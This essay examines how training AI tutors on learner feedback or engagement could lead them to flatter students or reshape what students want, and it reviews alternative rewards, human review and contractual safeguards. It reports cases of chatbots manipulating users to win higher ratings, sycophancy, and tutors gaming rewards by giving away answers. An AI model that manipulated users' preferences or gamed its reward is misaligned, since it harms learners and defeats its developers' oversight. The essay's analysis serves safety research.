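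In 2020, Kevin Yancey and Burr Settles, who worked for the language-learning app Duolingo, described how it had optimised its reminders on a large scale. A program chooses each learner's daily reminder from a stock of messages, and counts it as a success if the learner completes a lesson within two hours. A message works less well if the learner has seen it recently, so the program lowers its score for a while and then lets it recover. In a live test, this raised the number of daily users by 0.5% and the share of new users who stayed by 2%, compared with the company's previous method.

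A completed lesson is a better target than a click, since people can't learn Spanish without practising. But the program gives the same credit to a message that reminds a woman of her trip to Seville and to one that makes her dread losing her streak. The reported gains are in use of the app, so they show that a company can train a deployed learning product to bring people back, but not whether those people want to speak Spanish any more than they did before.

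### Making the learner easier to please

The argument that training for better ratings could lead a tutor to change what learners want is mostly theoretical. Carroll and colleagues' result about long horizons, and most of the eight objectives they compare, show how a system can gain by changing the person who scores it. Kanwal and Tran give the example of a recommender system that aims at immediate enjoyment and may offer more and more short, fast videos until its users lose patience with anything longer. A tutor could do the same with short problems without planning to, since short problems could earn good ratings now and also make learners less patient with long ones later.

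The closest thing to a demonstration is Williams and colleagues' task about risky choices, in which the chatbot learned to lead undecided users into a choice because those who made it gave higher ratings afterwards. But the task covered one decision in a short conversation with simulated users, and Williams and colleagues call the set-up unrealistic. They also tried training over as many as ten steps, which should allow a model to earn more reward for changing someone, but the training was too unstable to produce noticeably more harm than one or two steps did. They expect the harm to grow as methods for training over long conversations improve.

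Experiments with people have tested parts of the process. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to discuss personal matters with an agreeable, neutral or challenging chatbot for three weeks, or to use no chatbot. People generally preferred to take such matters to friends and family. By the end, this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale among those with the agreeable chatbot than among those with the neutral one. The agreeable chatbot's users were also slightly less satisfied with their real conversations (5.51 against 5.70), though they spent no less time with other people.

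Ibrahim and colleagues then had 500 people try all three chatbots without labels and choose one to continue with. The agreeable one was chosen by 54.6%, mostly because they felt it understood them. An agreeable chatbot can slightly shift what people want, and a company that trained on these choices would make its chatbot even more agreeable. In this study, however, instructions made the chatbot agreeable, so it doesn't show that training on people's choices would produce a chatbot that shifts what they want. The participants were also asking for personal advice rather than tutoring. A student who got used to a flattering tutor might come to find her teacher's comments harsh, but nobody has tested that.

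Getting answers can also change how willing people are to try. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 354 people worked on fractions, about half of them with an AI assistant that would give the solution if asked. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone the same three problems. Those who had used it did worse and were more likely to skip a problem, although wrong answers carried no penalty. Earlier studies had left open whether a tutor that gives answers on request can make people less inclined to try, and this is the best evidence so far that it can. However, the study covered a single session, and people may have skipped problems because they were annoyed at losing the assistant. If the effect lasts, students who use a tutor that gives answers will gradually come to like it more for giving them.

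A tutor's users can change for reasons other than how it treats them. In *Tailored to you* (2026), a Google DeepMind study, 992 people asked language models for advice every day for five days. Some models adapted to the person, using earlier conversations or a questionnaire, while others did not. Several changes in how people dealt with the models came mainly from repeated use rather than the tailoring. So if Mina is easier to please by spring, she may have got used to having a tutor.

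*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* describes OpenAI's plan, after withdrawing its flattering model, to give long-term user satisfaction much more weight. This should reduce flattery that people tire of. But users whose standards have shifted are also satisfied in the long term, so the same change rewards a model more for shifting those standards.

No published study appears to have trained a tutor on real learners' feedback and then checked whether the training changed what those learners wanted. A company could begin by asking students who use its trained tutor to rate the same few recorded lessons in September and again in June. Since the lessons would be identical, a change in the ratings would have to come from the students. If a student gave an easy lesson full of praise three stars in September and five in June, the company would know that her taste had changed. To find out whether the training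 had caused the change, the company would have to compare these students with a second group that used the untrained tutor.

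## Other training targets and safeguards

If the company showed Mina the same recorded lessons in June and found that she now preferred easy work and praise, it would have good reason to stop training on her ratings. It would then need another training target. Researchers have tried several, mostly with learning in mind rather than students' wants.

### Rewarding what a student can do alone

Developers can test what a student can do without the tutor, instead of asking what she thinks of it. In October 2026, Macina and colleagues published a method for training maths tutors with this kind of test, using a small language model as the student. The student model's mistakes were real, because nobody told it to act confused.

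Each problem in the training has a twin, with the same structure but different numbers or a different story. The student tries the twin 16 times before any tutoring. It then discusses the original problem with the tutor, and tries the twin another 16 times. Three conditions govern the score:

- The test uses the twin, which the tutor never discussed, so the answer to the original problem is no help.
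- During the test, the student can see what it wrote in the conversation but not what the tutor wrote.
- If another model judges that the tutor gave away the solution or said something false, the tutor gets a fixed penalty, however much the student improved.

If the student's success rate rises from p to q, the reward is (q − p) / (1 − p), the share of the possible improvement achieved. A rise from 40% to 55% gives a reward of 0.15 / 0.60 = 0.25, minus a penalty if the tutor was long-winded.

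A tutor trained without the penalty gave away the solution in 61% of conversations, compared with 31% for a tutor trained with it, yet their students improved by almost the same amount (0.23 and 0.25, respectively). Giving the answer no longer raised the tutor's score, but without the penalty it didn't lower it either, so the tutor kept doing it. Macina and colleagues ran this comparison only once, on their smallest model.

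Training changed how their largest tutor taught. They compared its behaviour before and after training in 100 simulated tutoring situations.

| What the tutor did | Share of its moves before training | Share after training |
|---|---|---|
| Asked a guiding question | 23.2% | 41.4% |
| Asked the student to justify an answer | 9.0% | 21.8% |
| Explained | 18.5% | 3.9% |
| Supplied an answer | 15.5% | 2.2% |
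| Encouraged the student | 1.7% | 2.0% |

Because the score doesn't depend on how Mina feels, this target removes the tutor's incentive to flatter her or make her easier to please, but it also gives the tutor no incentive to encourage her. Macina and colleagues call this an "affect gap". Their simulated student never gets fed up, so a tutor can question it for many turns with no penalty except the discount for length. After a month of such questioning, Mina might decide that she hates maths.

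The trained tutor also stopped setting work for students to do on their own. The benefits of independent work appear over many problems, and each training conversation covered only one. A student whose tutor never sets independent work has few chances to find out whether she would start a problem without the tutor.

Some evidence from human learners suggests that limiting help protects what they can do alone. In *Access Timing as Scaffolding*, Rotter, Benazet i Montobbio and Hernández-Leo (2026) had 105 university students read three short texts about social media and self-image and answer questions on them. One group could use a chatbot throughout and another never could. For the third group, a program trained on simulated students decided when to unlock the chatbot. Its training rewarded giving access after a struggle and penalised giving it too early. After a drawing game meant to clear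 their short-term memory, all the students took a test without AI.

The students with timed access averaged 5.11 out of 8, compared with 4.03 for those with unlimited access and 5.25 for those with none. So timed access did better than unlimited access, but no better than keeping the chatbot locked. It may have helped mainly by keeping students from using the chatbot, since 43% of those with timed access never used it. The researchers had strongly encouraged students to use AI whenever they could, which may have made unlimited access look worse than it usually is. They assigned whole sessions rather than individuals to each condition, and they didn't measure whether students wanted to read more about the subject.

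### More realistic simulated students

A tutor trained on a simulated student may learn to teach only that student. In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to make the simulation more realistic by training a model on many real learners' records, then training a copy further on each individual's. In chess, the copies correctly predicted a particular player's move 51% of the time, compared with 23% for GPT-5.4 when it was told to imitate the same players.

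They then used a simulator to train a chess tutor. In each round, the tutor was given a position and a bad move that a real player had made there, and commented on the move. The simulator used the comment to choose a new move, and a chess engine scored how much better it was than the original. The reward combined this improvement with scores for following the intended teaching style and describing the board correctly. For this, they used the model trained on many players, not the individual copies.

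Eight competitive players rated comments from this tutor and two others.

| Tutor | Comments with no misleading error | Quality of guidance (1–5) | Fit to a student who prefers questions (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training on simulated students | 75.7% | 2.99 | 2.80 |
| Trained with GPT-5.4 playing the student | 71.6% | 3.08 | 2.42 |
| Trained with StudentSim | 90.5% | 3.31 | 3.93 |

The improvement in accuracy is large, but a more realistic student may not explain it. Only the StudentSim reward included scores for style and for describing the board, and penalizing misdescriptions of the board should reduce errors whoever plays the student. Yang and colleagues reply that they could build these scores only because they had access to their own simulator's internals. That access is a practical advantage, but it doesn't show how much the realism contributed.

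The simulator may also follow advice too readily. After reading a tutor's guidance, it switched to the recommended move 91% of the time. But a language model wrote that guidance after the real players had moved, and the engine supplied the correct move. The records therefore don't show how those players would have responded, and some would have ignored good advice. The tutor's comment also stays in view while the simulator chooses its new move, an arrangement Macina and colleagues warn against, so the style score has to stop the tutor from simply naming the best move.

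Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their simulators model one response to one piece of guidance, not how a person learns and forgets over time. The simulators also don't model how a person's interests change. Doing so would require records of how students' wants changed under different tutors, which researchers have hardly begun to collect. Developers could use such a simulator to find out before release whether a tutor was likely to put students off a subject, but a less scrupulous company could use it to search for the most effective way to hook them.

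### Rewarding engagement within limits

Some companies will want to reward engagement whatever researchers advise, because it is easy to measure and good for business. In *MC-CPO*, Olukola and Rahimi (2026) propose letting them reward it only within limits set by what the student has mastered.

Their system keeps an estimate, between 0 and 1, of how well the student has mastered each topic. It may offer a topic only if her estimate for every prerequisite is above a threshold, which they set at 0.7 in most of their tests. She can't start quadratics, for instance, until she can expand brackets. Within the topics open to her, the system maximises engagement but must keep three costs below fixed limits:

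- repeated exposure to material without progress
- undemanding steps, such as hints and encouragement, that keep her busy without making her think
- engagement without any gain in mastery

Training penalizes the system for each unwanted effect that exceeds its limit, and increases the penalty until the effect comes down. In the simplest test, the system chose between an action that scored 1 for engagement and taught nothing, and one that scored 0.6 and taught something. After ordinary training, it chose the action that taught nothing 99.9% of the time, compared with 0.04% after training with the limits.

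Olukola and Rahimi also ran simulations, without live students, based on data from two real maths platforms: Junyi Academy in Taiwan and a Chinese platform whose records are known as XES3G5M. Mastery gains were 18% and 54% higher than with unrestricted training, respectively, and engagement was 3% and 7% lower. But the system met all three limits in none of the ten runs for Junyi and only two of the ten for the Chinese platform. For the Chinese platform, the unrestricted system's engagement score and all three costs match those from an invented course, to the last digit reported for that course. This makes it doubtful how much the real records affected the result.

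Olukola and Rahimi use the platforms' logs to argue that "reward hacking", their term for what this report calls feedback gaming, can already be observed directly in real tutoring systems. They counted correct answers that came without an upgrade in the student's estimated mastery. These made up 26.5% of the Junyi interactions they analysed (90,485 of 340,988) and 3.1% of the Chinese ones (6,269 of 199,605).

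The logs don't support this conclusion. If a platform upgraded a student after five correct answers on a topic, four of every five correct answers would come without an upgrade, even if she learned something from each. A student at the top level can't be upgraded at all, though she may sensibly be revising. Feedback gaming also requires a system that has learned to raise its score by the wrong means, and these logs only show students answering questions.

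The gap between the two platforms probably has more to do with how mastery was measured than with the students. Junyi issues its own upgrades, but Olukola and Rahimi estimated mastery on the Chinese platform from students' correct answers, so a correct answer would usually raise the estimate. They attribute the gap to the students, who answered 65% of questions correctly on Junyi and 83% on the Chinese platform. But more correct answers should mean more chances for a correct answer without an upgrade, not fewer.

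The limits could still be useful. They would stop Mina's app from giving her two easy problems every Saturday, since she would make no progress on them. However, the system would still be rewarded for engagement, so it could use a streak to keep her solving steadily harder equations until midnight without breaking any limit. Olukola and Rahimi also point out that slower learners would have fewer topics to choose from for longer. A boy stuck on fractions might never see the piece of geometry that would have interested him.

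### Choosing hints by their results

Another approach is to have people write everything the tutor can show students, and use data only to choose which item to show. Schmucker, Pachapurkar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students*, did this in six online science courses run by CK-12, an American non-profit. When a student got a question wrong, the system showed one piece of help, such as a hint or a paragraph from the lesson, and let her try again.

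For several months, the system chose the help at random, so that the researchers could compare the results fairly. They then had it use whichever item had worked best for each question. Statisticians call this kind of problem a multi-armed bandit, after a gambler who has to find out which slot machine pays best. The score for each item was

reward = 0.4 × (1 if the second try was correct, 0 if not) + 0.6 × (estimated ability at the end of the session)

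They included both parts because the help that works best for the current question isn't always the best for later ones. On one biology question about proteins in cell membranes, 77% of students succeeded on the second try after reading a paragraph, and 69% after a hint about the meaning of "mono-". Students who got the hint seemed to do slightly better over the whole session, but that difference could be due to chance. Two other pieces of help, both written by experts, left students no more successful than no help.

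In a live test of 166,000 sessions, the trained system did better than random choice in every course. In biology, students reached the target of ten correct answers in 71.2% of sessions, up from 67.6%.

This method leaves little room for manipulation, because the system can only choose from a list teachers can read and can't invent a compliment. It also doesn't need to know much about Mina. Schmucker and colleagues tested whether tailoring help to each student worked better than giving everyone the same item. Among roughly 7,500 pieces of help, tailoring clearly improved the second try for three and estimated ability for one. The questions mostly tested recall, so tailoring may matter more for harder work. But if a company says its tutor needs to track students' moods to teach well, a school can reasonably ask for evidence.

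The study provides much less evidence about what students wanted. The designers hoped to increase both knowledge and engagement but could observe neither directly, so they relied on answers and completed sessions. Students' reported confidence had almost no relation to these measures. To avoid data from early dropouts, the designers trained the system only on sessions in which a student had answered at least five questions. The system therefore learned nothing from the students who gave up soonest, some of whom may have done so because of the help they got.

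### Teachers who check every message

People can also check an AI tutor's messages before students see them. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), Google's LearnLM team and the maths platform Eedi describe a seven-week trial with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five British schools. When a pupil in the tutoring group got a question wrong, the platform randomly assigned her a human tutor or LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching. A human tutor read every message LearnLM drafted and could approve, edit or replace it.

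The tutors approved 76.4% of the 3,617 drafts unchanged or after changing only one or two characters, often to remove an emoji. They found five factual errors and nothing harmful. After a session with LearnLM, pupils got the first question on the next topic right 66.2% of the time, compared with 60.7% after a session with a human tutor alone. The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 points in favour of the human tutors to 12.4 points in favour of LearnLM.

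The tutors often supplied what Macina and colleagues' trained tutor lacked. About 44% of their edits changed the pace, usually because LearnLM kept asking questions after a pupil had had enough. One tutor described a typical reaction: "I've got it. I know what I'm doing. Can I go now?" Another fifth adjusted the tone. A tutor who remembered a pupil from earlier sessions could greet her by name, but LearnLM had no record of those sessions.

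This kind of review is good at catching bad messages but may miss a slow change in a pupil. Suppose a tutor sets Mina slightly easier problems each week and praises her a little more. A reviewer who saw any one of these messages would approve it, and might be right to. The harm would show only in the whole series, which no reviewer would see if a different person was on duty each day. The trial couldn't have detected such a cumulative effect either, because it switched pupils between LearnLM and human tutors from one session to the next.

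The reviewers' own standards may shift too. One tutor became disappointed whenever she got a session without the AI's suggestions, and several said they had learned new ways of teaching from it. They may simply have recognised good work. But people who rely on the AI's drafts may read them less critically, so a school should not depend on the same reviewers indefinitely.

To catch slow changes, someone could read a few pupils' complete records at the end of each term. They might notice that Mina had stopped trying problems before asking for help. This would take far less time than checking every message, which no company could do for millions of pupils.

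### Whether to score what students want

None of these methods scores whether students come to like the subject. This avoids some kinds of manipulation, but a tutor can still change what students want, and nobody is checking in which direction. A tutor trained only on test results, for example, could raise Mina's scores while putting her off maths, and its developers would record a success.

The alternative is to measure what students want and reward the tutor for improving it. But training will then favor the easiest way to raise the score. If the score comes from a questionnaire, the tutor may learn to give an easy, cheerful lesson just before it. If a language model checks for signs of curiosity, the tutor may learn to draw excited questions from students who don't care about the answers. The number of problems students do in their free time seems a safer measure, though rewarding them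 for keeping up a daily streak would raise it too.

So developers have to choose between a tutor that may produce able students who dislike the subject and one that may learn to fake or manufacture liking. No approach fully solves this problem, but some ways of using a measure of students' interest are safer than others. A company could measure interest without training on it, and investigate if it fell well below that of similar students who had no tutor. The tutor would get no credit for raising interest above that level, so it would be less likely to learn to fake or manufacture it.

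Even this protection can weaken over time. If the company tests five versions of its tutor each year and always releases the one students like best, it is still selecting for tutors that students like, though more slowly and with much less room for gaming than it would through thousands of rounds of training.

### Limits on how far a tutor may change a student

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran propose a limit on changes to people's preferences. They compare how preferences develop with an AI system to how they would have developed under some baseline, and suggest that in education the baseline might be a human tutor. This avoids the main fault of a strict ban on influence, which would hardly let a tutor teach.

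Let D(t) be the distance at time t between the expected preferences of students with the AI tutor and those of students with the baseline tutor. The rule has two parts:

- D(0) + D(1) + … + D(T) ≤ B, which limits the total difference over the whole period.
- D(t) ≤ δ at every t, which limits the difference at any one time.

For example, suppose students rate their liking for maths from 0 to 10 and all start at 3. With human tutors, the average rises to 3.5, 4 and 4.5 over three terms. With the AI tutor, it rises to 4, 5.5 and 6.5. The differences are 0.5, 1.5 and 2, which add up to 4. If B is 5 and δ is 1, the AI tutor stays within B, the limit on the total, but exceeds δ, the limit for each term, in the second and third terms.

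The rule would catch a tutor that quickly made students dependent on praise. But it measures only the size of a change, so an AI tutor that was unusually good at interesting students in maths would also break it. This may be acceptable, since a company that wants to change millions of children's interests more than a teacher would should have to ask first. Because the rule uses an average, it could also miss large changes in individual students. If the tutor made half the class love maths and the other half hate it, the average might not move.

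Kanwal and Tran have two requirements besides endorsement on reflection and sound knowledge. A system should not deepen conflicts between a person's wants, such as Mina's wish to keep her streak and her wish to get some sleep. When the system is unsure what the person wants, it should keep their options open.

They present this as a starting point. They leave open how to measure preferences, which baseline to use and where to set the limits, and they haven't tested the proposal on anyone. The choice of baseline matters because a typical human tutor may not be a very demanding standard. In the benchmark that Macina and colleagues used, human tutors gave answers or solved problems jointly with the student in about 29% of their moves.

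### Safeguards outside the training

Kanwal and Tran also distinguish what an AI system does from the interface that people design around it. Mina's day counter is part of the interface, so a better training reward would not remove it. Schools and companies therefore also need safeguards outside training. The EU's ban on manipulative techniques covers only the worst cases, but a school can demand more in its contract.

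A company could begin by telling students and parents what it wants the tutor to make students care about. A useful notice would be short and specific: "This tutor tries to get pupils to attempt a problem before asking for help, and to enjoy algebra. We train it on tests that pupils take without it. We do not reward it for time spent in the app." Parents could accept the first aim and object to the second, and if the notice were false, the school would have grounds to cancel. In the British trial, the researchers told pupils that their tutors might use AI, but the screen didn't show when they did. A notice about aims would have to tell pupils more. It wouldn't be enough, since many people won't read it and streaks can still keep those who do coming back to the app.

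The school could also ask each student about her preference-change preferences, meaning how she is willing to be influenced. Her teacher should ask, rather than the tutor, because a tutor that benefits from a yes could learn to ask when she is most likely to agree. The teacher should ask again each term and treat "I don't know" as a no to anything designed to bring her back to the app.

Students need an easy way to stop the tutor's influence or change its direction. This is different from letting Mina avoid the work by switching to a tutor that gives answers. She should be able to turn off streaks, reminders and attempts to interest her in proofs in one step and without penalty, and the tutor should not plead with her to reconsider. She should also be able to ask for some geometry instead. Students who have come to depend on praise need these controls most but are unlikely to use them.

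Follow-up can reach students who never complain. Without waiting for a three-year trial, a school could take the tutor away from some randomly chosen classes for a month each year and see what the students still do by choice. These results would also be hard for a tutor to game, because training needs thousands of scores and these would arrive only once a year. But by the time a school learned that a tutor had put its students off maths, they might already have dropped the subject.

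All of these safeguards work better if the people who set the tutor's aims don't profit from its use. A school board could choose the aims, and independent researchers could write the tests and keep the questions about students' interests away from the company. The US Air Force Academy does something similar when each calculus professor marks one exam question for the whole year group. The school could pay a fixed fee per student, so that the company earned nothing from extra sessions.

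This would remove one conflict of interest, but people who don't profit from a tutor can also misuse it. The Chinese government did not need to sell its politics textbooks, and it used them to shift students' views in its favour. A public body that set the aims for every AI tutor in a country would have even more power, because a tutor can respond and adapt to each child. Parents, teachers and older students should therefore have a say in the aims, and the body should have to publish them.
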